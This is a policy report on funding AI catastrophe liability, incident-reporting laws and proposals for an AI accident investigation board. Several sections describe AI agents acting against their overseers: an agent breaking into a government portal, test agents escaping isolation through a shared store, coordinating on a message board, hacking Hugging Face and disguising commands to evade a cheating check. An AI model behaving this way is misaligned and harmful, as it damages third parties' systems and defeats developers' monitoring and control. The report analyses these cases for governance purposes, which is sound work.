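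A poorly timed insurance mandate could act as a ban. If Congress required $1 billion of cover while insurers would sell only $300 million, no developer could comply. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, whose author works for an AI insurer, therefore recommends a narrow mandate that would cover only catastrophes and encourage the main developers to form a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. The mandate would also bar developers from relying on a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a captive adds no outside money and so could fail along with the developer.

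A single mutual insurer would not lose members to a cheaper, laxer competitor. But if five developers each paid $100 million a year, it would hold only $500 million after the first year, so it would need the right to demand more money from its members after a disaster.

The Price-Anderson Act already sets up such an arrangement for US nuclear operators. Each operator buys private cover, all operators contribute if an accident costs more than that, and the government is the backstop after both layers. CSIS describes a possible AI version from *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, with about $500 million in the first layer and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. If the pool held $20 billion and Heron caused $30 billion of damage, the first two layers would pay $20.5 billion, and taxpayers or the victims would bear the other $9.5 billion.

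In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) questions whether states should use public money this way when a technology, unlike vaccination, does not clearly produce a public good.

It is also easier to tell when a nuclear scheme must pay than when an AI scheme must. The US has roughly 100 commercial reactors at known sites, whereas a flaw in Heron could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once, some of which might have failed for other reasons. Insurers can also dispute what kind of event occurred. When the NotPetya cyberattack hit the drug company Merck in 2017, its insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied, and the $1.4 billion dispute lasted until January 2024. A law on AI catastrophes would have to define them in advance and name an official to certify them.

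### AI risk bonds

An AI risk bond, proposed in 2026, would raise the money from investors. Suppose Heron's maker sells $500 million of these bonds. The investors' money, known as the principal, goes into escrow, and the company pays them interest. If a harmful event described in the bond's terms occurs, some or all of the principal goes to the victims. Otherwise the investors get it back. Unlike a deposit, the bond lets the company keep its own cash. The victims don't depend on an insurer staying solvent, but they can't get more than $500 million from the bond.

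The company that issues the bond would choose the trigger, the event that makes the bond pay. Supporters argue that a fixed official list of triggers would soon be out of date, because nobody can foresee every way an AI system might go wrong. They expect investors to demand a higher yield if the company chooses a bad trigger.

The proposal includes a mathematical model of that yield. Reconstructed from its assumptions, the model has two equations:

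> p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^((μ − τ) ÷ s))
>
> (1 − p) × (1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar)

In the first equation, p is the chance that the bond pays victims. It depends on the AI system's expected impact μ, the uncertainty about that impact s, and the trigger τ, a negative number that marks how bad the impact must be for the bond to pay them. In the second, R is what investors get back per dollar if the bond isn't triggered, r is what a safe investment returns, and a measures how much investors dislike risk. The second equation sets R just high enough to make the bond as attractive as the safe investment.

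Suppose the safe investment yields 4% and a is 1:

| Case | μ | s | τ | Chance of payout | Bond yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 1 | −4 | 1.8% | 7.4% |
| Better expected impact | 1 | 1 | −4 | 0.7% | 5.2% |
| Less uncertainty | 0 | 0.8 | −4 | 0.7% | 5.2% |
| Trigger harder to reach | 0 | 1 | −5 | 0.7% | 5.2% |

The second and third rows illustrate the model's two results. Yields fall when the expected impact improves, so a company that makes Heron safer can borrow more cheaply. They also fall when uncertainty shrinks, which rewards a company for disclosing more. The second result holds only if the expected impact is better than the trigger. This condition should usually be met, because few people would buy a product expected to cause a disaster. The model is theoretical and uses no data from real bonds.

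The last row shows a serious flaw in letting issuers choose the trigger. Investors lose money only when the bond pays victims, so they prefer a trigger that is almost impossible to reach. Although they may well demand a higher yield when a trigger is vague, they would accept a lower one when it is narrow. Heron's maker could promise to pay only if a cyberattack closed every hospital in the country for a week, and the bond's yield would fall just as if Heron had become safer. To protect victims, a regulator would have to set a minimum standard for triggers.

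AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), which proposes similar bonds, compares three kinds of trigger:

- A court award is accurate but slow.
- A measurable event allows quick payment, but it is hard to find one that reliably indicates a catastrophe.
- A total for losses across the whole industry avoids arguments about which company was to blame, but it weakens each company's incentive to be careful.

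A measurable trigger is harder to design for AI than for storms, where a weather station provides an independent measurement. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* notes that an AI system's error rate varies with the test, the tester and the model version.

Investors would rely on auditors to rate the developer's precautions and the bond's trigger. Because the developer would pay the auditors, supporters propose safeguards much like those for private verifiers, along with a ban on consulting for companies they rate. These rules would help reduce bias, but the ratings are meant for investors, so even an honest auditor might give a good rating to a bond that would hardly ever pay victims.

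The bonds would also be expensive. AI Frontiers estimates that a developer would pay 10% to 14% of the principal each year, even if the expected loss were only 2%. Investors would demand a higher return because they cannot measure the risk well and because an AI catastrophe would probably also bring down their technology shares. At those rates, five developers paying $10 million a year each could support a fund of about $350 million to $500 million.

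A developer would pay $100 million to $140 million a year for $1 billion of cover. A $1 billion deposit that earned no interest would cost it $80 million in the first year if it could have earned an 8% return elsewhere. The bond suits a company that does not have $1 billion to spare. However, the investors, not the company, would lose their principal in a disaster, so the bond deters the company only through the yield it pays. The AI Frontiers proposal would tie each developer's payments to an independent safety index, which nobody has built yet.

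### Making rivals pay

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that if a frontier AI developer goes bankrupt, the other frontier developers should pay the liabilities it can't. He borrows the idea from the associations through which US insurers cover the customers of a failed insurer. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it is, using a formula that might include its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

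Suppose Heron's maker owes victims $30 billion and can pay only $10 billion. If four other developers have risk scores of 40, 30, 20 and 10, they would cover the remaining $20 billion by paying $8 billion, $6 billion, $4 billion and $2 billion. Nobody would have to lock up money beforehand, but the victims would have to wait while the companies raised it. Some catastrophes would be too large for the whole industry to cover. Friedman cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

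The suggested inputs mostly measure a company's size. A developer that improved its safeguards and halved its chance of causing a catastrophe would still owe the same share, unless the formula also used something like examiners' findings.

Friedman expects the companies to monitor one another, because each could lose billions through a rival's carelessness. They might agree on outside audits, share tools for controlling their models or form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have. But a developer that owes 10% of any shortfall gets only 10% of the savings from preventing one, so it may leave the monitoring to others. To monitor its rivals, it would also need to see their most valuable secrets.

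Nuclear power gives some support to both views. In 1975 Congress made reactor operators share the cost of large accidents, but the operators did not found a joint body to inspect one another's plants until 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. They also had less to hide from one another than AI developers do, because most had local monopolies.

The companies could also use their safety talks to collude. Executives who meet to discuss delaying a dangerous model could agree to put off price cuts or set standards that keep newcomers out. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be lawful already, but he suggests an explicit exemption from antitrust law to remove doubt. Because so few companies are involved, a narrow exemption would be safer, covering only written agreements that a regulator has approved and published.

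Sharing the cost might tempt a developer to take more risks. Friedman's main answer is to make that developer spend everything it has before the other developers pay. He admits this could backfire if the company's collapse interrupted important safety work or handed its staff and technology to a less careful owner. In that case, the others could pay earlier and treat the money as a loan. A US law might also be unable to make foreign developers, such as Chinese laboratories, contribute.

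### When the money is due

Insurance, shared liability and bonds triggered by a court ruling pay out only if the developer is legally responsible. Under ordinary negligence law, victims of an attack that used Heron would have to prove that Heron's developer was careless, though most of the evidence would be on the company's computers. Strict liability would make the company pay for harm its model caused even if the company had been careful. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* recommends strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for certain uses.

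The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill. It would make developers strictly liable when an AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or destroys at least $1 billion of property. These totals could come from one event or add up over any 12 months. If one company trained the model and another modified it, victims could recover the full amount from either. Victims of harm below the thresholds would have to rely on existing law.

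The EU withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. Its revised product liability rules, which cover software sold from 9 December 2026, don't require proof of carelessness, but the victim must still show that the product was defective.

Strict liability would make claims easier to win, but it would not set aside money to pay them. It would also raise insurance premiums and the amounts that other developers might have to cover. Lawmakers could combine the schemes, for example by having an insurer pay first and other developers pay only when the insurance and the company's own assets ran out.

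| Scheme | Who puts up the money | Who sets the price | What triggers payment | If losses exceed the fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow deposit | The developer, before sale | A commission of experts | Damage caused by the product | Victims claim on the developer's other assets |
| Compulsory insurance | An insurer or mutual, from premiums and reserves | The insurer | A valid claim under the policy | The developer pays what it can; a layered scheme adds an industry pool and the state |
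| AI risk bond | Investors, before any harm | Investors, using auditors' ratings | The event in the bond's terms | Victims claim on the developer's assets |
| Shared residual liability | Other frontier developers, after the harm | A formula set by law | Damages beyond what the responsible developer can pay | Victims go unpaid unless the state steps in |

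## Reporting incidents to the regulator

A scheme to compensate victims works only if someone finds out that a model has done harm. Often only the developer knows at first, so several laws and bills require developers to report certain incidents to the government.

### Who reports, to whom and how fast

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, S.B. 53 | In force | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovering the incident |
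| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after deciding that an incident has occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe it |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | House bill | Frontier developers, to the under secretary for AI security | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe it |
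| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Disputable (see below) | Makers of high-risk systems, to the authority of the country where the incident occurred | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, published in July 2025 | Developers of the largest general-purpose models, to the AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |

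Under the three American texts, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must also tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

The American duties apply to every frontier developer regardless of revenue, although California can fine only the large ones for failing to report. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) identified only two publicly known frontier developers in January, OpenAI and xAI. Other developers may be covered without outsiders knowing.

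The status of Article 73 is unclear. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists it as in force since 2 August 2026 for AI in certain regulated products, such as toys and lifts. But the Commission's plan to postpone the high-risk duties also covered the rules that define which systems are high-risk. A toy maker could therefore argue that it has no high-risk system to report on yet.

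A different article of the Act covers general-purpose models and requires developers of the largest ones to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets the deadlines in days. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

A first report can be very short. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a brief description and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer can amend the report later. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) requires the same information. Both states could let developers follow federal reporting rules instead, if those were at least as strict, though New York would still require a copy of each report.

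### Which events count

California's law defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) repeats them almost word for word. The July bill before the U.S. House of Representatives starts from the same list but drops the injury requirement in two places.

| Event | California and New York | FRONTIER Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | No harm needed | No injury needed if the breach is serious |
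| The developer loses control of a model | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | No harm needed | Only if it leads to a listed harm or a serious breach |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls | No harm needed, but the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk | The same | Not a separate trigger |
| A catastrophic risk comes true | Harm needed | Harm needed | Far smaller harms count, such as a single death |

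If thieves copied Heron's weights and kept them hidden, the FRONTIER Act would give its maker 72 hours to report the theft. California and New York would not require a report until the theft led to a death or injury, by which time the thieves could have made any number of copies. This is the worst gap in the state laws, because early warning matters most before a theft has hurt anyone.

The deception trigger avoids that mistake but leaves a lot to the company's judgement. If Heron switched off its maker's monitoring software, the maker would have to decide whether this materially raised the risk of an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property. The trigger sensibly excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, since otherwise careful testers would have the most to report. It covers only deception of the developer. In September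 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model tended to deceive users, and that tendency alone would not be reportable.

The EU's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A hiring program that unlawfully marked down older applicants could qualify, though no American text in the table would cover it. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), one aim of reporting is to let authorities spot harmful patterns early. Discrimination often becomes visible only when many decisions are compared.

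### The Medicare portal breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and it retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) called the breach the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

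Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in Australia's parliament to reconstruct how the breach was reported. After the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI reviewed billions of test and training runs, and by 12 August its security team had recorded the Medicare breach. On 10 September OpenAI emailed a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff first looked at the email about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about it on 23 September, and *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported his criticism of OpenAI's response.

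The email came 83 days after the breach. For the first 54 days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, or at least had no record of it. It then took another 29 days to tell Australia, and a reporting deadline could have shortened only that second period. The table assumes that the agent ran on a frontier model and that OpenAI knew enough on 12 August for each deadline to start running.

| Text | Would it have covered the breach? | Deadline if it had | Who would have heard |
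|---|---|---|---|
| S.B. 53 | Probably not, since nobody was hurt | 27 August | California's emergency office |
| RAISE Act, had it been in force | Probably not, for the same reason | 15 August | New York's financial services department |
| FRONTIER Act, had it been law | Probably, as a loss of control | 15 August | The under secretary and any state attorneys general who had opted in |
| Article 73 | No, because the agent was not a high-risk system and the breach was outside the EU | None | Nobody |
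| Code of Practice | Arguably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August | The AI Office |

The FRONTIER Act does not define "loss of control", so OpenAI could have argued that it never lost control, because it could have stopped the agent at any time. That argument would be weak, since the agent's break-in went unrecorded for weeks, but Congress could rule it out by making unauthorised access to someone else's computers a separate trigger for reporting. The Code's coverage is also uncertain, because lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act applies to internal models.

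New York's law also covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). California's law has no express territorial limit of this kind.

None of these texts would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. California's officials may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the law does not list foreign governments. New York's may send one to "other governmental entities", which might include the Australian government. A better law would also make the developer notify the owner of the computers its model had entered, because the owner is usually in the best position to limit the damage. The owner needs a contact who reads urgent messages at once.

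### When a company knows

OpenAI waited because it wanted to give the government a full account and needed time to investigate, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026). It later admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A short first report with later amendments deals with this problem, since OpenAI could have filled in California's four items on the day it recorded the breach.

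Deciding when the reporting period starts is harder. Suppose a Heron agent escapes its maker's control and disrupts a hospital's computers, and a patient is injured. On 1 June an engineer notices odd traffic to the hospital. On 4 June the security team concludes that Heron probably caused the injury. On 12 June the company's lawyers decide that this was a critical safety incident.

| Clock starts when the company | Report due |
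|---|---|
| Has facts that support a reasonable belief (FRONTIER Act and New York) | 7 June |
| Formally decides that an incident occurred (New York's governor's memo of December 2025) | 15 June |
| "Discovers" the incident (California) | 19 June, or 27 June if discovery means the lawyers' decision |

In Governor Kathy Hochul's memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the only trigger for reporting was a formal determination that an incident had occurred. A company could have delayed its report by putting off that determination. The final law, which Hochul signed in March 2026, closes that gap by also requiring a report when there is a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

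Even that test does not cover a company that fails to look for incidents. OpenAI would not have missed any of these deadlines during the 54 days before it recorded the breach, and a developer with poor monitoring will have less to report. California addresses this indirectly by requiring large developers to publish a framework explaining how they identify critical safety incidents, and to follow it. The state could therefore penalise a developer that promised to review its agents' logs every day but checked them twice a year. However, each developer writes its own framework and can make it vague. The FRONTIER Act would have the under secretary set minimum requirements for these frameworks, which could include how often developers check for incidents.

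A regulator can estimate how many incidents developers fail to report by comparing their reports with those from other sources. Suppose developers report 20 incidents in a year, victims, journalists and employees report 15, and six appear on both lists. The developers then reported 40% of the incidents known from the other sources. If they reported the same share of all incidents, the total would be 20 ÷ 0.4, or 50. The true total is probably higher, because conspicuous incidents are more likely to appear on both lists.

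### Near misses and trivial reports

Shortly before it broke into the Medicare portal, the same agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. OpenAI decided this did not meet its own criterion for disclosure, because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". Yet the failed attempt was a useful warning of how the agent would respond to obstacles.

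The 2025 bill in the New York State Senate covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. The Medicare breach might well have qualified, and perhaps the failed attempt before it, but the final law replaced this definition with California's.

Aviation shows that people will report near misses if doing so is safe. NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots and air traffic controllers receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, removes names before it shares what it learns.

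AI could produce far more reports than aviation does. If an agent tried to go somewhere off limits in one run in a million, a billion runs would produce 1,000 incidents. The FRONTIER Act requires the under secretary to review every report from a developer. At a day each, reviewing 1,000 reports would take one official more than four years.

Penalties for failing to report can make over-reporting worse. A company that risks a fine for missing a report but loses nothing by filing an unnecessary one will file whenever it is unsure. US banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 fiscal year, far more than investigators could follow up.

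It makes sense to separate urgent reports from routine ones. A developer could be required to report a stolen model or a successful intrusion into someone else's system within 72 hours, and to send a monthly table of failed attempts showing the type of model, the target and the safeguard that worked. Officials could then look for a sudden rise in attempts without reading a report on each one. They would still need to check samples, because the developer would decide which attempts had failed.

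### Whistleblowers

If a company keeps an incident quiet, its employees may be the only people who can reveal it. California protects only those whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a breach of S.B. 53, or about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

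Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. Anyone who uses it gets monthly updates on the investigation. The company's officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing, see the reports every quarter.

California's new whistleblower protections would have been little help to an OpenAI engineer who wanted to warn Australia in August 2026. They do not cover reports to foreign governments, S.B. 53 probably did not require the breach to be reported, and few people would call a break-in at a statistics portal a catastrophic risk. California's older whistleblower law might have protected the engineer for telling a US agency that the intrusion broke computer-crime law. The new protections also cover only employees, which excludes the contractors who do much of the work at AI companies.

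The EU's protection is broader. Its whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 and covers contractors and former staff as well as employees. The AI Office has also had a channel for anonymous reports since November 2025.

All three American texts let the public report incidents. Officials must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. That saves time, but an employee's anonymous warning could go unread for months. OpenAI's email similarly sat in a public inbox, though for a much shorter time.

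### Whether a report can be used against its author

A developer that reports an incident gives officials evidence that something went wrong. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws, so a journalist cannot get them through a records request. But the exemption alone does not stop a victim's lawyer from asking a court for a copy, and California's S.B. 53 does not limit how the state may use a report against the company that wrote it. New York's office must consider sending reports to the attorney general. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general who opted in would receive the reports and could sue over breaches of the same section.

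Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, read the governor's memo as letting companies limit their liability by separating what they controlled from what others did. The final law's reporting section has no such clause. A company can still make this distinction in its report, but a court need not accept it.

A US company cannot refuse to report an incident by claiming the right against self-incrimination, which only individuals have. But its lawyers can advise it to describe the incident as vaguely as the law allows.

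A 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure offers a better model. It bars courts from admitting the incident report, or drafts written only to prepare it, as evidence. Regulators may not base an enforcement action solely on what they learned from the report. The underlying logs and emails can still be obtained by other legal means, so a negligent company does not gain immunity by reporting. An AI law could copy this protection but withhold it from late reports, which would give a company's lawyers a reason to favour reporting early.

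## Investigating accidents and sharing the findings

Officials usually receive an incident report before anyone knows what caused the incident. California's S.B. 53 leaves the developer to find the cause. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, note that companies still decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out. They also choose who investigates. Airlines and aircraft makers in the US lost that choice decades ago, and several proposals for an AI accident investigator use US aviation as their starting point.

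### How the transportation board works

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, as well as major accidents on railways, roads, pipelines and ships. It began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, and Congress made it independent in 1974. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. According to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), it had 416 employees in September 2025 and a budget of $145 million, and took on more than 1,300 new domestic cases a year.

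The U.S. Code's *Title 49* and the board's own regulations set out how an investigation works:

1. Evidence: investigators may enter the accident site, and nobody may move an aircraft's wreckage except as the board's rules allow. The board alone decides how to test the wreckage, who does the testing and who watches.
2. Parties: companies whose products or staff were involved may lend technical experts to the investigation. They may not send lawyers or insurers.
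3. Testimony: the board can issue subpoenas and question witnesses under oath. Like the FTC, it has to go to court if someone refuses.
4. Probable cause: the board decides what probably caused the accident. Other agencies can help to investigate but have no part in this decision.
5. Publication: the board must put its report online for free. If a report takes more than two years, the board has to explain why to Congress and send an update every 90 days.
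6. Recommendations: the board proposes changes to regulators, companies and others. The transportation secretary must reply within 90 days but may refuse.

The board cannot punish anyone for ignoring its advice. By September 2025 it had issued 15,682 recommendations, and 1,143 of them, about 7%, were still open. The other 93% include some that failed, because the board also closes recommendations that the recipient has rejected.

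The party system gives the board help from engineers who know the machine, and it lets the manufacturer start fixing a fault before the final report appears. But these engineers work for companies that may face lawsuits over the accident. A RAND study warned about this conflict of interest around 2000. The board can expel a party that breaks its rules, as it did with Tesla in 2018 after the company published its own account of a fatal crash involving Autopilot.

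### Finding causes without assigning blame

An accident investigator looks for anything that would have prevented the accident, including steps that nobody had a legal duty to take, while a court decides whether someone broke the law or owes damages.

One of the board's AI cases illustrates the difference. In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, but did not charge Uber. The board gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but it also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors, and traced both to an inadequate safety culture. It found that the car's software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

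US law bars anyone from using the board's accident report, including its conclusions, as evidence in a damages suit, although courts may admit the investigators' separate factual reports. Victims can still sue, but they need their own experts to prove fault. The rule is meant to encourage candour, since an engineer can admit a mistake without the board's conclusion about it reaching a jury.

This protection does not give witnesses immunity from prosecution or stop other agencies from investigating under their own laws. If the attorney general notifies the board that an accident may have been an intentional crime, the FBI's investigation takes priority, though the board may continue its own.

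No comparable rule protects investigations of AI accidents. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists the inquiries into the Hugging Face breach, including those by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. Most of these bodies can take a company to court, which gives OpenAI's lawyers good reason to control what its staff say. OpenAI's outside security experts, including CrowdStrike, were working for its lawyers. Companies often arrange this so that legal privilege covers the findings.

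Nguyen and colleagues worry about the opposite problem. They argue that investigators who talk of "rogue" agents and study only the model's behaviour could overlook management's decisions and so help the company defend itself. The warning is fair, but the Uber report shows that investigators can examine management closely without deciding who should pay.

### Proposals for an AI accident board

In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman called for independent oversight of important algorithms, and he later proposed a National Algorithm Safety Board modelled on the NTSB. He described three kinds of oversight: reviewing plans before an algorithm is used, monitoring it in operation and investigating its failures. A single board with all three tasks would have a conflict of interest, because it could have to investigate the failure of a hiring program it had approved.

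In *Foundations for the Future*, Stix (2021) listed investigation among four possible roles for a new AI institution. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, argued in 2024 that a safety board could find the root causes of significant AI incidents and use its findings to advise developers, lawmakers and the public. In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience wanted the government to investigate major incidents and draw lessons that would apply across industries.

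The Hugging Face breach prompted new calls for action, including a bill in Congress that would let the government shut down risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*). In September, experts called for a new federal investigative agency (Common Dreams, 2026, *'Urgency Is Real'*). Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, urged the government to look for systemic failures and use the findings to write regulation.

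GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the same month, proposes compulsory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use. Developers would have to plan how to fix the failures, and someone would check that they had done so.

According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR, a research group that tests AI models, wants investigators to first establish the facts, such as which models took part, what safeguards were active and whether the agents deceived people or colluded. They would then look for the root cause, for example by tracing the behaviour to particular training runs, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests shorter initial ones to give the public basic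 facts sooner.

All of these are still proposals, as is the FRONTIER Act, which would let the under secretary order an extra assessment after a serious incident. If the developer's usual private verifier carried out that assessment, it might be investigating safeguards it had already approved.

### The record of the Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has tried a board of this kind for cyberattacks. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and it started work in the Department of Homeland Security in February 2022. Its members were officials and private security experts, many of whom kept their jobs at technology companies.

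The board published three reviews. The best known, from 2024, covered a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service that exposed the accounts of senior US officials. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had published a likely explanation of how the intruders obtained a crucial key. It later admitted to the board that this explanation was inaccurate, but corrected it publicly only after the board had asked repeatedly. An independent investigator can therefore get a company to correct its account even without the legal power to compel it.

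But the board was weak in other ways. It had no subpoena power and depended on companies' cooperation. Biden's order directed it to start with the SolarWinds breach of 2020, but it reviewed a flaw in widely used software instead. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed all its members while they were investigating Chinese hacking of US telephone companies. It could do this easily because the board rested on an executive order. An AI board would be stronger with a statute, fixed terms for its members and its own subpoena power.

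The board would also need its own computing budget. The independent investigators of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 in free computing credits, and a public board should not have to rely on such gifts.

### What the EU requires

Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, the maker of a high-risk system must investigate its own serious incidents, assess the risk, correct the problem and cooperate with the authorities. It must also inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes. This rule is useful for protecting evidence, but it doesn't require the maker to get permission for the change.

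EU rules require the developers of the largest general-purpose models to record and report serious incidents and possible fixes. OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, but GovAI points out that the rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. The AI Office could use its power to evaluate models after an accident, but it doesn't have to.

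Self-investigation is even harder when several companies are involved. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how responsibility for an AI agent can be divided among the company that trained the model, the one that built the agent and the one that uses it. If a hospital's scheduling agent failed, the company that built it might have to investigate without access to the model's training records.

### The Hugging Face breach

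The breach began with ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability that OpenAI ran with some safeguards switched off to see what its models could do. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they could all download software from a shared store. OpenAI's technical report gives most of the following dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–26 May | Agents in training start leaving one another notes in the store. Some use a flaw in it to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team notices |
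| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert during a hacking test. On-call staff decide the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI discovers that the store has been compromised and takes it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8–13 July | Agents create a new message board, reach the internet and break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the incident and tells Hugging Face |
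| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and outside investigators publish theirs |

The outside investigators were two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the six days they spent at OpenAI. They took no payment for the work.

### Preserving and reading the evidence

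After a breach, a company needs to shut down and rebuild the affected computers quickly, which can destroy evidence. When OpenAI took the store offline on 5 July, it preserved the contents. After 20 July it wiped compromised machines and began rebuilding others. It had locked down the weights of the main models by 23 July, but on 29 July it found that another version from the same family was still in use.

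Leaving the evidence in place can also be dangerous. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found a digital key and other material that earlier agents had left in the store. They used it to regain administrator access. Investigators therefore need a copy that no running agent can reach. For an accident like this one, it would contain:

- the exact version of each model, plus versions saved before any training that may have caused the behaviour;
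- the instructions and tasks the agents received;
- a record of every tool the agents used, with the commands and results;
- the program that scored the test;
- alerts, staff messages and records of who decided what.

The records may also be false. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had disguised some of their commands as other commands, though only on a small scale. They did this because they wrongly believed the scoring program would check the transcripts for cheating. A separate log outside the agents' control would let investigators spot such changes.

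The amount of evidence was another problem. METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, so it gave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. It also had trouble with the private vocabulary of the agents it was investigating. It first took "PHASEONE" to be a stage of one of their projects, and learned only on its third visit that this was an agent's name.

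Investigators also need the victim's records. OpenAI and Hugging Face realised they were looking at the same event partly because both had found the same stolen credentials. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Hugging Face's account supported OpenAI's statement that its models acted without malicious intent. GovAI recommends more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its developer, which would have helped Hugging Face in the four days after its announcement.

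### Interviews and reruns

Interviews can explain why staff made the decisions recorded in the logs. An investigator would want to ask the on-call staff why they let the test continue on 27 June, and their managers why tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not understand the significance of the agents' messages at the time. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company had failed to act on several warning signs. The METR team could not pursue this because OpenAI's response and the earlier incidents in training were outside the agreed scope. A board with subpoena power could have investigated both without OpenAI's agreement.

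Investigators then rerun the events. Unlike a broken aircraft part, which gives much the same result in every test, a model can respond differently to identical instructions. Suppose Heron deletes a customer's files in one run out of 200. Investigators who repeat the request 100 times have about a 61% chance of never seeing the deletion. They would need about 600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

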